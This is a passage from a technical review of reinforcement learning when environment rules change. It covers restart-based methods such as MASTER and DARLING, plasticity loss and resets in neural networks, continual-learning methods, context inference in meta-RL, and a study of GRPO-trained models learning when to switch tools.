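In the smallest task, which has 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps per episode, this gives one probing episode in about 5,200, or ten in the whole run. Each probing episode adds at most one observation to any stream. With the published alarm threshold, the test needs at least 14 observations in a stream to raise an alarm, even if they switch perfectly from 0 to 1. Probing at this rate therefore could not have triggered a restart in that task, where the rules changed as often as every 76 episodes on average. Either the tested version collected observations in some other way, or the learner inside DARLING performed well without restarting.

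The evidence for restarts is broader in bandit problems, where a learner chooses repeatedly among options. *DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method on real data that included stock prices, clicks on news articles and computer processor performance. The method did better than MASTER and the others tested. In simulations with gradual drift, it also beat discounting methods designed for that situation. In these tests, the method monitored the learner's ordinary choices as well as its probes, so it had much more data for detecting changes.

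### The dispute over MASTER

Wei and Luo (2021) introduced MASTER, a method for adapting almost any learner to changing rules, in *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Without Prior Knowledge*. They claimed that its regret bound grows with √(LT), where L measures the number of changes, and that the designer doesn't need to know L. Their paper contains a proof but no experiments.

MASTER divides time into blocks and runs one copy of the learner over each whole block. At random times it also starts fresh copies that last for shorter periods, and the shortest one covering the current step chooses the actions. A fresh copy has no old data, so it can discover that a previously poor option has improved. MASTER restarts everything if either of two tests finds a large enough discrepancy:

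- A copy earned much more than the learner's lowest recent estimate of the best possible reward.
- Rewards over the whole block were much lower than the learner's estimates.

*Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) showed that the discrepancies the tests require are often impossibly large. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither discrepancy can exceed 1, but in a run of a million steps even the easier test requires at least 5.2.

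The researchers say a run must last at least 1.24 billion steps before the tests can trigger. That figure fits the stricter of the two tests. Under the same formulas, the other could trigger from about 80 million steps. Both figures assume ideal conditions. For a simple choice between two options, the researchers put the minimum at 143 billion steps.

MASTER's regret bound has a similar problem. For a million steps, the bound is about 1.4 billion, but an agent can't lose more than a million when each step's reward is at most 1. The bound becomes informative only beyond about 4 × 10¹⁴ steps. In bandit simulations, MASTER behaved much like an algorithm that restarts at random, and methods with dedicated change detectors did better.

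In the DARLING paper, Gerogiannis and colleagues also report an error in MASTER's proof. MASTER decides whether to start each short copy by something like a weighted coin flip. The proof treats these flips as independent, with fixed odds, given that the current block is still running. They object that the flips affect when the block ends, because a short copy can trigger the test that ends it. They tried to remove the condition that the block is still running, but ran into another problem. They doubt there is an easy fix and think the bound could be invalid unless someone proves it in a completely different way.

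This objection may be weaker than it looks. In the version of MASTER's pseudocode reproduced in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the coin flip for a copy happens when the copy would start. Whether the block is still running then depends only on earlier flips, so it shouldn't change the odds of the new one. Other conditions in the same step of the proof might still be a problem.

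Wei and Luo don't appear to have published a reply or correction, so whether the bound holds is unsettled. This also affects the transformer paper, which bases its own regret guarantee on MASTER. The calculations of when the tests can trigger don't depend on the alleged error, so MASTER's practical weakness would remain even if the proof is sound.

### What a full reset throws away

After the key swap, a full reset erases everything the agent has learned, even though only the lock has changed. In four of DARLING's five tabular tests, sudden changes likewise alter only the rewards, so everything the agent has learned about moving around is still correct. All five alternate between two sets of rules, so an agent that had stored its old policies could reuse one instead of relearning it.

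The learner used in those tests cannot easily keep the right part of what it has learned, because it stores the expected return of each action instead of a model of the environment. When a goal loses its reward, the values of all the actions that lead towards it change. A learner that recorded transitions and rewards separately could keep the transitions. Alami and colleagues combine change detection with a model-based learner of this general type.

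Some restarts are unnecessary. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) notes that some algorithms restart after any detected change, while others restart only when the best option may have changed. An agent following the second rule would not restart because of a new lock on a door it never needs.

Keeping old knowledge doesn't always help. In the environments used to prove the lower bound, only the hidden choice changes, while the tree and the rewards stay the same. The bound applies even to an agent that remembers everything else perfectly, because the agent still has to search for the one thing that changed. Selective repair helps most when the change is easy to locate, as when a familiar key stops working.

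### From small tables to neural networks

DARLING's tabular version needs separate records for every state, which an agent that sees camera images can't keep. The version for linear MDPs avoids listing every state, but it needs a known set of features that describes both rewards and transitions exactly. A neural network has to learn its features, and they change during training.

DARLING's guarantee also requires the learner inside it to have near-optimal regret while the rules stay fixed. Researchers have proved this for some tabular and linear algorithms, but not for PPO or DQN with their usual neural networks. Adding a change detector to one of those agents might work well, but the guarantee wouldn't apply.

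Fully resetting a neural network means training it again from random weights, which would take most agents in the HackAtari study nearly 39 days of play after every change. Starting again can still be faster than continuing from the old policy, as it appeared to be for PPO in Balloch's maze when harmless lava became deadly.

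## Retraining a neural network after the change

Designers usually keep the trained network and continue training it under the new rules, so it starts with value estimates that are confident but wrong.

Suppose the agent values standing at the locked door with the yellow key at 0.95. A standard one-step update moves a state's value towards r + γV(s′), the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. After the key swap, the agent tries the key, gets no reward and stays in the same state. With γ = 0.99, the new target is 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94, so the failure barely lowers the estimate. Even if every update moved the value all the way to its target, halving it would take 69 failures. Multi-step updates, which add up rewards over many steps before relying on an estimate, correct the error faster.

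Other changes cause errors that are too large. An agent that expects 0.9 from crossing lava that used to be harmless may instead receive −1, and the episode may end. Balloch warns that such errors can produce oversized updates. All states share the network's weights, so these updates can ruin estimates that were still correct.

The trained policy also has little randomness left, so after a key swap nearly all the new data will at first concern the yellow key.

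Agents such as DQN and Dreamer train on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions. If the buffer holds the last million steps, only about 10% of each sample comes from the new rules 100,000 steps after the change. PPO avoids this because it trains on recent experience and then discards it, but that leaves it with no stored experience to reuse.

### Loss of plasticity

The network may also have become worse at learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) says a network has lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than it would improve a freshly initialized network. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier, because a network can remember the old rules perfectly and still be slow to learn new ones.

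In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long sequences of tasks. In one sequence, each task was to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and houses. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly in early tasks. The tasks did not get harder, but by the 2,000th, the networks did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

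Three signs accompanied the decline. Some hidden units became inactive, meaning they output zero for every input. No gradient flows through such a unit, so the weights leading into it stop changing. In a test with scrambled images of digits, up to 25% of units were inactive after 800 tasks. The remaining weights kept growing, which tends to slow learning, and more units duplicated one another. These signs don't fully explain the decline, because dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off during training, made plasticity loss worse without noticeably worsening any of them.

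The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small step to each ordinary update:

1. Update a running score of each hidden unit's usefulness, u ← 0.99u + 0.01|h|Σ|w|, where h is the unit's output and the w are its outgoing weights.
2. At a very low rate, select the least useful unit among those past a minimum age. In one experiment, this replaced one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 updates.
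3. Give that unit new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero, so that it doesn't disturb the network's current output.
4. Protect it from replacement until it reaches the minimum age, because its score starts at zero.

With this method, the image networks kept learning well for 5,000 tasks. On the last task, they reached their best accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, while a completely reset network needed about 125. Replacing a few units therefore preserved useful knowledge that a full reset would have destroyed.

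### The walking ant

Dohare and colleagues also trained PPO agents to control a simulated four-legged "ant". Every 2 million steps, they changed the friction between its feet and the floor to a random value between 0.02 and 2.00. Standard PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. PPO with continual backpropagation and a mild penalty on large weights recovered after each change, with little or no lasting decline.

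Part of the trouble came from Adam, the optimizer that PPO normally uses. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the usual settings, the first average covers roughly the last 10 updates and the second roughly the last 1,000. If a gradient jumps from near zero to a steady high value, the tenth update is about 6.5 times the nominal step size. When both averages cover about 100 updates, as in the researchers' tuned version of PPO, the tenth update is about 0.3 times the nominal size. Tuned PPO performed much better, but its performance also declined after the first two changes.

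The ant also failed when friction never changed. Standard PPO improved for about 3 million steps, then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. Long training can therefore cause the damage by itself. The agent forgot how to walk and then couldn't relearn it.

Plasticity loss may matter little for an agent that faces only one or two changes. In another image experiment, networks that learned classes in stages did better than retrained ones for the first 40 classes and fell behind only later. PPO took longer to adapt to deadly lava than to learn the maze from scratch. Plasticity loss could explain this, but so could wrong value estimates or too little exploration.

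### What causes the loss

Liu and Mou (2026) argue in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* that loss of plasticity is largely due to abrupt changes. When they repeatedly gave images of digits new random labels, an ordinary network's training accuracy fell from 100% to the level of guessing within 50 tasks. When they moved from each set of labels to the next in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect.

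Dohare and colleagues' results only partly fit this. Their networks also lost plasticity on a problem that changed slowly, and the ant's controller failed even though its environment did not change. Liu and Mou tested only supervised learning, where a designer can freely blend old and new data. After a key swap, an agent trained on such a blend would keep learning from successes with a key that no longer works.

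Other researchers have proposed causes inside the network. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues) found that the loss function becomes flat in most directions at the start of a new task, before learning fails, so gradients no longer show how to adjust the weights. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to shrinking gradients and offers a way to restore their size in agents with replay buffers. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points to a decline in the effective learning rate and finds that raising it can help the network learn useful features again. These accounts may describe parts of one process, but nobody has identified a single cause that holds across settings.

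### Primacy bias and resets

Deep agents can also learn too much from their earliest experience, a problem called primacy bias. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues proposed periodically resetting the last few layers of the network in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The replay buffer is kept, so the reset layers can relearn from all of it. Resets raised the average score of SPR, an Atari agent, from 0.380 to 0.478, with the top and bottom quarters of the results excluded.

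Hussing and colleagues later disputed this explanation. They argued that value estimates grow out of control early in training, when the agent has tried few actions, and that overfitting to early data is not the main problem.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence for both views. They trained SAC agents on three simulated walking and running tasks with noise in the observations or actions. At intervals, they gave the network small random corrections to learn and measured the share of its error that it could remove in a fixed number of steps:

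plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before

Plasticity fell most sharply early in training. In the four-legged running task with heavy observation noise, ordinary SAC's value estimates also exploded, and the agent never recovered. The estimates did not explode in the humanoid walking task, but agents still often failed. Under observation noise, resetting all the networks every 200,000 steps worked best, and adding layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale, made resets less effective.

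Neither experiment included a rule change. These resets depend mainly on the buffer containing good training data, and a rule change makes some of that data wrong. After the keys swap, a reset network trained on an unfiltered buffer would relearn that the yellow key opens the door. If an agent has no large buffer, a full reset leaves it with little data to relearn from.

### Keeping rules that may return

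If the yellow key might work again next week, the agent also has to avoid catastrophic forgetting. Methods for this fall broadly into three groups. Replay methods mix stored experience from earlier tasks into training. Regularization methods penalize changes to weights that mattered before. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known of these, adds a penalty proportional to

Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

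where θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after the old task and Fᵢ is an estimate of its importance to that task. The third group gives each task its own part of the network. PackNet freezes some of the weights after each task, while ProgressiveNet adds a new set of units.

*Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several methods on Continual World's CW10, a sequence of ten robot-arm tasks. Forward transfer measures how well an agent learns new tasks compared with one that resets before each task.

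| Method | Average performance | Forward transfer | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset before each task | 0.020 | 0 | 0.370 |
| Keep training one network | 0.020 | −0.123 | 0.240 |
| PackNet | 0.292 | −0.086 | 0 |
| ProgressiveNet | 0.325 | −0.034 | 0 |

Keeping separate parts of the network for each task prevented forgetting completely, but none of these methods learned new tasks better than a network trained from scratch. PackNet and ProgressiveNet had only three runs each, so the difference between them is uncertain.

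Regularization methods such as EWC often protect old skills but make new ones harder to learn. In *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for teams of agents, EWC kept forgetting low but transferred badly to new tasks, and PackNet best balanced retention and transfer. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), tuning EWC for a PPO agent did not significantly reduce forgetting. Replay looks more promising for agents with world models. In *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026), it gave the best forward transfer and about half as much forgetting as plain continued training. PackNet almost eliminated forgetting, but each task left less of the network free for the next.

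Stored knowledge can also go out of date. *Don't Forget the Critic* (Poole, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) studied DQN agents that repeatedly met the same five tasks, for example *Flappy Bird* with progressively narrower gaps. Its replay method stores the agent's earlier value estimates and penalizes departures from them, but this preserves the agent's mistakes if it had not finished learning a task. The researchers therefore collect examples throughout training and refresh the stored values whenever the task returns, which improved learning and reduced forgetting compared with the original version.

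In these benchmarks, the designers know when the task changes, and refreshing the values requires a label for each task. A hidden key swap is harder, because a single network whose only input is the current grid can't give the yellow key a high value under one set of rules and a low value under the other. Replaying the old values would interfere with learning the new ones. The agent needs separate policies or an extra input that identifies the current rules.

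In *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) found that the best policy for an old task was often not the best starting point for another. They trained agents on a series of grid worlds that later returned. For each task, their system stores about 256 competent policies that behave differently. When a task arrives, the system briefly trains a varied selection of these policies and continues with the one that seems to adapt best. Agents recovered faster on returning tasks this way. The brief trials use experience from the changed environment, so they should count toward recovery time.

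NAPPING, which Xue (2024) describes in *Advancing AI Capabilities for Dynamic Physical Environments*, keeps the old policy and learns different actions only for the regions where that policy now fails. In four test environments, including *Angry Birds*, NAPPING adapted within a few episodes. The method suits changes that leave most of the old policy correct.

### Choosing which experience to replay

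Dreamer normally draws one random batch from its buffer and uses it to train both its world model and its policy. Balloch's dual objective priority sampling (DOPS) chooses data separately for the world model, the actor (the policy) and the critic (the value estimates):

1. Draw 20% of the world model's batch at random and 80% by priority. The priority is higher for transitions that the agent has seldom trained on and for those the model predicts badly. This part comes from an earlier method, Curious Replay.
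2. Update the world model, then imagine a sequence of future steps from each state in the batch.
3. Measure how far the critic's estimates are from the values that each imagined sequence implies.
4. Train the critic on the two thirds of sequences with the largest errors and the actor on the two thirds with the smallest. One third of the sequences go to both.

The critic trains on the experience where its estimates are most wrong, while the actor mostly avoids learning from bad estimates. For large errors, the critic's loss grows linearly rather than quadratically, which limits oversized updates. New experience gets priority without a change detector, and the randomly sampled share keeps some older data in use.

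Balloch tested DOPS on a simulated two-legged walker whose thighs either lengthened from 0.175 to 0.3 metres or shortened from 0.3 to 0.175. Each method had five runs and 100,000 steps to adapt. After the thighs shortened, DOPS adapted about 1.5 times as fast as random sampling but no faster than Curious Replay. Its results varied less between runs. Its clearest advantage over Curious Replay came before the change, when it learned to walk in about half as many steps.

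These experiments support prioritizing new and badly predicted data, but they don't show that separating the actor's data from the critic's speeds up recovery. Balloch also planned tests with swapped keys, new lava and a heavier four-legged robot, but the reported results cover only the walker.

### What to keep, reset, relabel or discard

The following order puts cheap and reversible steps first. It combines the mechanisms above, and the studies have not tested it as a whole.

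1. Save copies of the networks and the buffer. If the old rules return and the agent relearns them as slowly as the first time, it should have kept a copy.
2. Sort the buffer. Keep transitions that the change doesn't affect, and discard those that contradict the new evidence. If only the rewards have changed and the new reward function is known, relabel the stored rewards. If nobody knows what changed, sample recent data more often. A return that stays low until old data leave the buffer suggests that the agent kept too much. A quick rise followed by wide swings suggests that it has too little data left.
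3. Reset the optimizer's running averages but keep the network's weights. A second sharp drop soon after training resumes points to oversized updates.
4. Train the critic on new data before changing the policy, and reset its last layers if it remains wrong. If predicted values stay far above a flat return, the critic still reflects the old rules. If the reset was unnecessary, the return will fall further and take longer to recover than in a run without it.
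5. Increase exploration, then reduce it again. A flat return with accurate value predictions suggests that the agent isn't finding an alternative. If the return levels off too low but jumps when the random actions stop, exploration has gone on too long.
6. Replace inactive units, or reset the whole network, only if a fresh network learns faster from the same data. Recoveries that become slower and less complete with each change suggest that this step came too late. If the return falls to the level of random play and then repeats the original learning curve, a full reset has thrown away knowledge the agent could have used.

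## Adapting without retraining by inferring the hidden context

Retraining after a key swap takes hundreds of thousands of steps or more. An agent that had already learned to use both keys could find out which one works now in a few attempts. It would use recent experience to estimate the hidden context and adjust its behaviour to that estimate, without changing the network's weights.

### When to give up on the key

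Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, use a small puzzle to work out exactly how much evidence justifies a switch. A locked chest blocks the exit, and a key and a hammer lie next to it. Normally the key opens the chest on 80% of tries and the hammer does nothing. In 5% of cases the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does, but a failed try with the key looks the same whether or not the lock has changed.

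After k failures, the probability that the lock has changed is

π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

The 0.05 is the chance that the lock has changed, in which case the key always fails. The other term is the chance that the lock is normal and the key fails k times through bad luck. The probability that the lock has changed starts at 5% and rises to 21%, 57% and 87% after one, two and three failures.

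Suppose the agent has one attempt left. The hammer succeeds with probability π and the key with probability 0.8(1 − π), so the hammer is the better choice once π passes 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. After one failure, the key has a 63% chance of working and the hammer has a 21% chance. After two, the key has a 35% chance and the hammer has a 57% chance. The agent should try the key twice and then switch to the hammer. If locks changed in 30% of cases instead of 5%, a single failure would raise π to 68%, and the agent should switch immediately.

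Run and Ding give the general form of this calculation. An agent's belief in a set of rules ξ, given its record of past steps, is

b(ξ) ∝ p(ξ) × ∏ p_ξ(o′, r | o, a)

Here p(ξ) is the probability of those rules before any evidence. The product multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded results under those rules. Every step counts equally, however old it is.

The puzzle has two possible worlds with known probabilities. For a robot walking onto loose gravel, nobody can list every possible surface or write down the probability of each joint movement on it, so researchers train neural networks to approximate the inference.

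### Four ways to learn the inference

Most of these methods belong to meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks to learn to adapt quickly to a new one. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used a recurrent network, whose hidden state carries information from one step to the next. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduced PEARL, which samples a guess about the context and acts on it. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) gave the policy a full belief about the context, including how uncertain that belief is. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) gave a four-legged robot a module that estimates the context from the robot's latest movements.

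| Method | Input to the inference | What trains the inference | What changes at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | Every state, action, reward and end-of-episode signal, in order | Total reward over several episodes of one task | The network's hidden state |
| PEARL | An unordered collection of past transitions and rewards | Accurate value estimates, with a penalty on unnecessary detail | A sampled context vector, redrawn each episode |
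| VariBAD | All states, actions and rewards so far, in order | Predicting past and future states and rewards | The mean and spread of a belief, updated every step |
| RMA | The last 50 states and actions | Matching a context vector computed from the simulator's true settings | A context vector, updated ten times a second |

The RL² network learns to explore without being told how. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training for total reward teaches it to explore quickly, because the sooner it identifies the task, the more reward it can collect in the remaining episodes. On problems with five options of unknown value and ten tries, it earned 6.7 on average, compared with 6.6 for the Gittins index, a method designed for such choices. With 50 options and 500 tries, it earned less than the Gittins index, 439 compared with 464. When Duan and colleagues trained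 the same network to copy the Gittins index, it matched that method's performance, so the network could represent a better strategy than the one reinforcement learning had found.

PEARL converts each transition into a bell-shaped distribution over possible context vectors and multiplies these distributions. It then draws one vector from the product and acts for a whole episode as if that guess were correct. Keeping the guess fixed gives the agent time to test it, for example by walking all the way to a place where the goal might be. In a navigation task that gave reward only near a hidden goal, PEARL began to adapt after about five episodes. A version that kept a single best estimate instead of a distribution couldn't solve the task because it couldn't try different guesses.

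Acting on one guess at a time is still wasteful. Zintgraf and colleagues show this in a grid where the goal could be in any of several squares. An agent that samples guesses walks to one square, then picks another, and often crosses squares it has already ruled out. This agent took six episodes to match one that knew where the goal was. VariBAD learned to search the possible squares in a sensible order and matched the informed agent from the third episode.

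The robot's training has two phases, both in simulation. In the first, an encoder compresses 17 numbers describing the environment, such as friction, payload and motor strength, into a context vector of eight numbers. The policy learns to walk using this vector. A real robot has no access to the true settings, so in the second phase a separate module learns to estimate the vector from the last half second of movement. The policy acts on the module's estimates during this phase, and because the early ones are poor, the training data include stumbles. Kumar and colleagues note that the vector doesn't have to identify the cause of a problem. If two combinations of friction and payload need the same correction, the module can treat them as one.

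Without further training, the real robot then walked over sand, mud, tall grass and hiking trails without failing in any trial. It succeeded in 70% of trials down steps on a hiking trail and 80% of trials over a pile of cement or pebbles. The simulator contained no stairs, vegetation or sinking ground.

### Why a change partway through is harder

An agent starting a new task has little evidence, but all of it applies to that task. If the rules change partway through, most of the agent's evidence describes rules that no longer hold.

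Suppose the key has already opened the chest ten times when someone changes the lock. In the puzzle, a changed lock never opens with the key, so even one success proves that the lock was normal. If the agent assumes that the rules stay fixed, the probability of a changed lock is now zero and will stay there through any number of failures. If the agent instead allows a 1% chance of a change before each attempt, the probability rises to 5%, 23%, 61% and 89% over the next four failures, and the hammer becomes the better choice after the third. The evidence is identical in both cases. (Some Bayesian models of human reversal learning allow for changes in the same way.)

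A trained network is unlikely to hold a belief of exactly zero, but its training can still build in the assumption that the task won't change. In RL², the task stays fixed throughout a trial and the hidden state is reset before the next one, so training never rewards the network for discounting what it learned a few episodes earlier. VariBAD also treats a task's rewards and transitions as constant.

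PEARL's encoder ignores the order of events, so data from the old rules keeps influencing its estimate after a change, as it does in any learner that averages all its data. If 200 transitions come from the old rules and 20 from the new, and all are equally informative, the old ones contribute 91% of the average. PEARL would need a separate change detector to determine when to discard the transitions it has collected.

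The walking robot handles changes better for two reasons. Its module uses only the last half second of movement, so evidence from before a change is soon discarded. The simulator also changed the environment's settings at random, with a listed probability of 0.004. If that is the probability per step, the settings changed about every 2.5 seconds, and the robot learned to handle changes while walking.

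A short window works only when evidence arrives continually. Friction affects almost every step a robot takes, but an agent in a maze may try a lock only once in several hundred steps. A 50-step window would no longer include the result by the time the agent reached the next door. The module also receives no rewards, so it can't detect a change that affects only the reward.

A recurrent network could in principle learn to remember rare evidence but discard it once it is outdated. It would need to be trained on trials in which the rules change partway through, and designers would have to create a suitable range of such changes.

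### Predicting the next context

Some changes follow a pattern. If the correct key alternates between yellow and blue each episode, an agent that infers the context only from current evidence will begin every episode expecting the wrong key.

Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, designed an agent called LILAC for this kind of problem. They assume that the hidden context z stays fixed within an episode and then moves to a new value with probability p(z′ | z), which depends only on the current one. LILAC learns three things together:

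- An inference network takes a completed episode and estimates its context. It trains by helping a second network reconstruct the episode's transitions and rewards.
- A recurrent network predicts the next context from earlier ones. A KL divergence penalty keeps the inferred contexts and the predictions close together.
- A policy chooses actions from the state and the context.

At the start of each episode, the policy receives the predicted context. If the correct key alternated, LILAC could fetch the right one immediately. In simulated tasks with changing conditions, it did far better than methods that didn't account for the changes. Unlike the other agents here, LILAC also keeps updating its weights between episodes, so its results don't come from inference alone.

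LILAC is less suited to a sudden, unpredictable key swap. Its policy uses one predicted context for the whole episode, so the first failure with the yellow key can't influence the agent's actions until the next episode. If swaps are rare and random, the best prediction is nearly always that nothing will change. LILAC's advantage therefore depends on how regular the changes are.

### Which old experience is still valid

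Newer agents often feed their record of past steps into a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. In this approach, called in-context reinforcement learning, the model's weights stay fixed and the agent adapts by conditioning on the record. When the rules can change, the agent has to decide how much to rely on each part of the record.

Run and Ding call an item in the record valid if the agent makes better decisions with it than without it. They measure the value of an item c at time t as

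νₜ(c) = E[Q(with c) − Q(without c)]

where Q is the expected return of the chosen action. Suppose an agent has one attempt at a door and two keys, and its only useful record is of the yellow key opening that door. With the record it succeeds every time, and without it half the time, so if success is worth 1, the record is worth +0.5. After the keys swap, the record makes the agent fail every time, and its value is −0.5. If the old rule returns, the value goes back to +0.5.

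Age is therefore a poor test of whether a memory is still valid, and so is past success. Similarity can mislead too, because a system that searches its memory for situations like the current one will find plenty of yellow keys and locked doors from before the swap. A memory can also be partly valid, since the old episode still shows correctly where the door is.

For the same reason, giving a model a longer record can make it better or worse. The longer record may add evidence it needs, but it may also add outdated evidence, which can outweigh a few new failures. Run and Ding call the second problem context inertia. They recommend testing an agent on the same schedule of changes with several kinds of record, including the full history, only recent steps, and a history cut exactly at the change. If the agent does much better with the cut history than with the full one, it can act well under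 the new rules but isn't discounting old evidence properly. If it does badly with both, the problem has another cause.

The training data also matters. One common method, algorithm distillation, trains a model on the full learning histories of other agents so that it learns to improve as they did. If the rules never changed in those histories, the model may learn that whatever earned a high return early on will keep doing so. Designers sometimes filter out low-return episodes to get cleaner data, but this may remove the episodes that show an old strategy failing.

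### Latent context learning in 2026

Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, applied context inference to behaviour foundation models, which are agents that train without rewards and learn to pursue many goals. At test time, a vector fitted to observed rewards selects the goal. The agents work well in a single environment but fail when training covers several, because an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in learns a compromise that suits none of them.

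Latent context learning uses a transformer to estimate the environment's hidden properties at every step. The transformer is trained to work out which action led from one state to the next and to predict a compressed description of the next state. Both tasks are easier for a network that has identified the current dynamics. The researchers delay the actions in its input by two steps so that it can't copy the answer to the first task.

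The researchers tested the method on a simulated humanoid that had to imitate recorded human movements while wind and gravity varied. Context inference cut the tracking error from 132.7 to 121.5. An agent trained without these variations had an error of 117.2, which they treat as a rough limit, so the method closed about 72% of the gap. Under conditions outside the training range, the error fell only from 151.6 to 145.9.

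The full system, MetaBFM, combines this context estimate with standard meta-reinforcement learning. It trained on 10,000 variations of a walking body, with reward only for walking forward. On new bodies, it could learn to walk backward or crouch from the rewards it received during the test, and it kept improving well beyond the two episodes per body it had in training. An agent with only standard meta-reinforcement learning couldn't adapt to these new rewards. But MetaBFM's success rates were near zero on all five unfamiliar tasks in a robot-arm benchmark. Inferring the context helps an agent choose among behaviours it has already learned, and these tasks probably required new ones.

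None of these tests changes the hidden task during a trial. MetaBFM might handle such a change badly, at least when it affects the reward, because it estimates the goal by regression on all the rewards so far. The paper lists a decay setting of 1, which presumably means old rewards never lose weight. A lower setting would give old rewards less weight, though Grigsby and colleagues don't report trying one.

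### Reinforcement learning makes models more decisive

The key-and-hammer puzzle also shows how training affects an agent's tendency to switch. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 9 million written games in which a scripted player chose the hammer with exactly the probability π(k) that the lock had changed. The researchers could therefore compare each model with the right answer, which is impossible for a model trained on ordinary text.

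Before any reinforcement learning, the models had copied the player closely. They gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two, while the correct beliefs were 21% and 57%. They also switched sooner for rules that changed more often.

However, an agent wins more often if it always picks the tool it thinks is most likely to work than if it picks each tool in proportion to its beliefs. After two failures, with one attempt left, an agent that picks the hammer 57% of the time opens the chest in about 47% of games, while one that always picks it succeeds in 57%. Reinforcement learning rewards the second strategy, and the table shows how this training changed the probability of choosing the hammer.

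| Situation | Better choice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock changes in 5% of cases, one failure | Key | 22% | 10% |
| Lock changes in 5% of cases, two failures | Hammer | 56% | 77% |
| Lock changes in 30% of cases, one failure | Hammer | 67% | 84% |

Reinforcement learning made the models more persistent or quicker to switch, depending on which earned more reward. On new problems, it closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible policy. As a side effect, the probabilities no longer match the belief that the lock has changed, so an operator can't infer one from the other.

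### When the right switch is too rare to learn

The researchers then made early switching rarer in the training games by mixing in a second player who kept trying the key until it had failed four times. When the hammer appeared in one of every 23 decisions made after two failures, 9 of 10 training runs with small groups learned to switch. When it appeared in one of every 232 or less often, none of 90 runs did. In those runs, reinforcement learning kept rewarding the key, which usually worked, and cut the small probability the models had given the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

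This follows from how the training algorithm, GRPO, works. It makes a group of attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that did better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. A group teaches the model to switch only if at least one attempt picks up the hammer at the right time and wins. The expected number of such groups is

D = Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ]

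where N is the number of attempts in a group, qᵢ is the chance that a single attempt at problem i switches and wins, and the sum covers all the groups in a run. The researchers calculate D from the original model before training begins. In 400 runs, about 35 expected successful groups gave even odds of learning to switch. With 10, about one run in ten learned, and with 80, about nine in ten.

Large groups did worse because too few of them could include a successful switch. With the same total number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. The larger groups left room for just 400 problems. About 20 of those would have a changed lock, and only about half of the 20 would allow enough steps for two failures and a switch, so only about ten groups could succeed. Showing each of the 400 problems eight times raised the result to 10 of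 10 runs.

With four or eight times the original training budget, 15 of 20 runs also learned the switch that had appeared in one of 232 decisions, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. Splitting the same budget into short runs that each restarted from the original model worked less well. Only 3 of 10 attempts with eight short runs produced a run that learned to switch, compared with 9 of 10 attempts with one long run.

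Of 210 runs near the threshold, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine rules tested, 53 on all nine, and only 19 on some but not all. A developer who does a single run could therefore easily draw the wrong conclusion about whether a model can learn to switch. In one run, the probability of switching on a particular rule rose by 93 percentage points although the model had never tried the alternative tool for that rule during reinforcement learning. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool after failures.

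The figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle and training recipe. With a lower learning rate, for example, training needed two to three times as many successful groups. In all 13 recipes the researchers tried, the number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or problems. However, the models had at most 85 million parameters, used a language of 108 words and symbols, and trained only with variants of GRPO. Each lock also stays the same throughout a game, so the study tests whether new evidence can override a habit from training, not whether a model can discard evidence from earlier in the same episode.

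The researchers also tested OLMo-3-7B, a language model with ordinary pretraining. After one failure, its final version switched tools 95% of the time when its prior association between tool and obstacle was weak and 74% of the time when it was strong. But it won only 60% of games with normal locks, mostly because it gave invalid replies. As a result, the researchers could not yet run reinforcement learning on it or test whether the count holds for a model of that size.

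## Training on many rule variants before deployment

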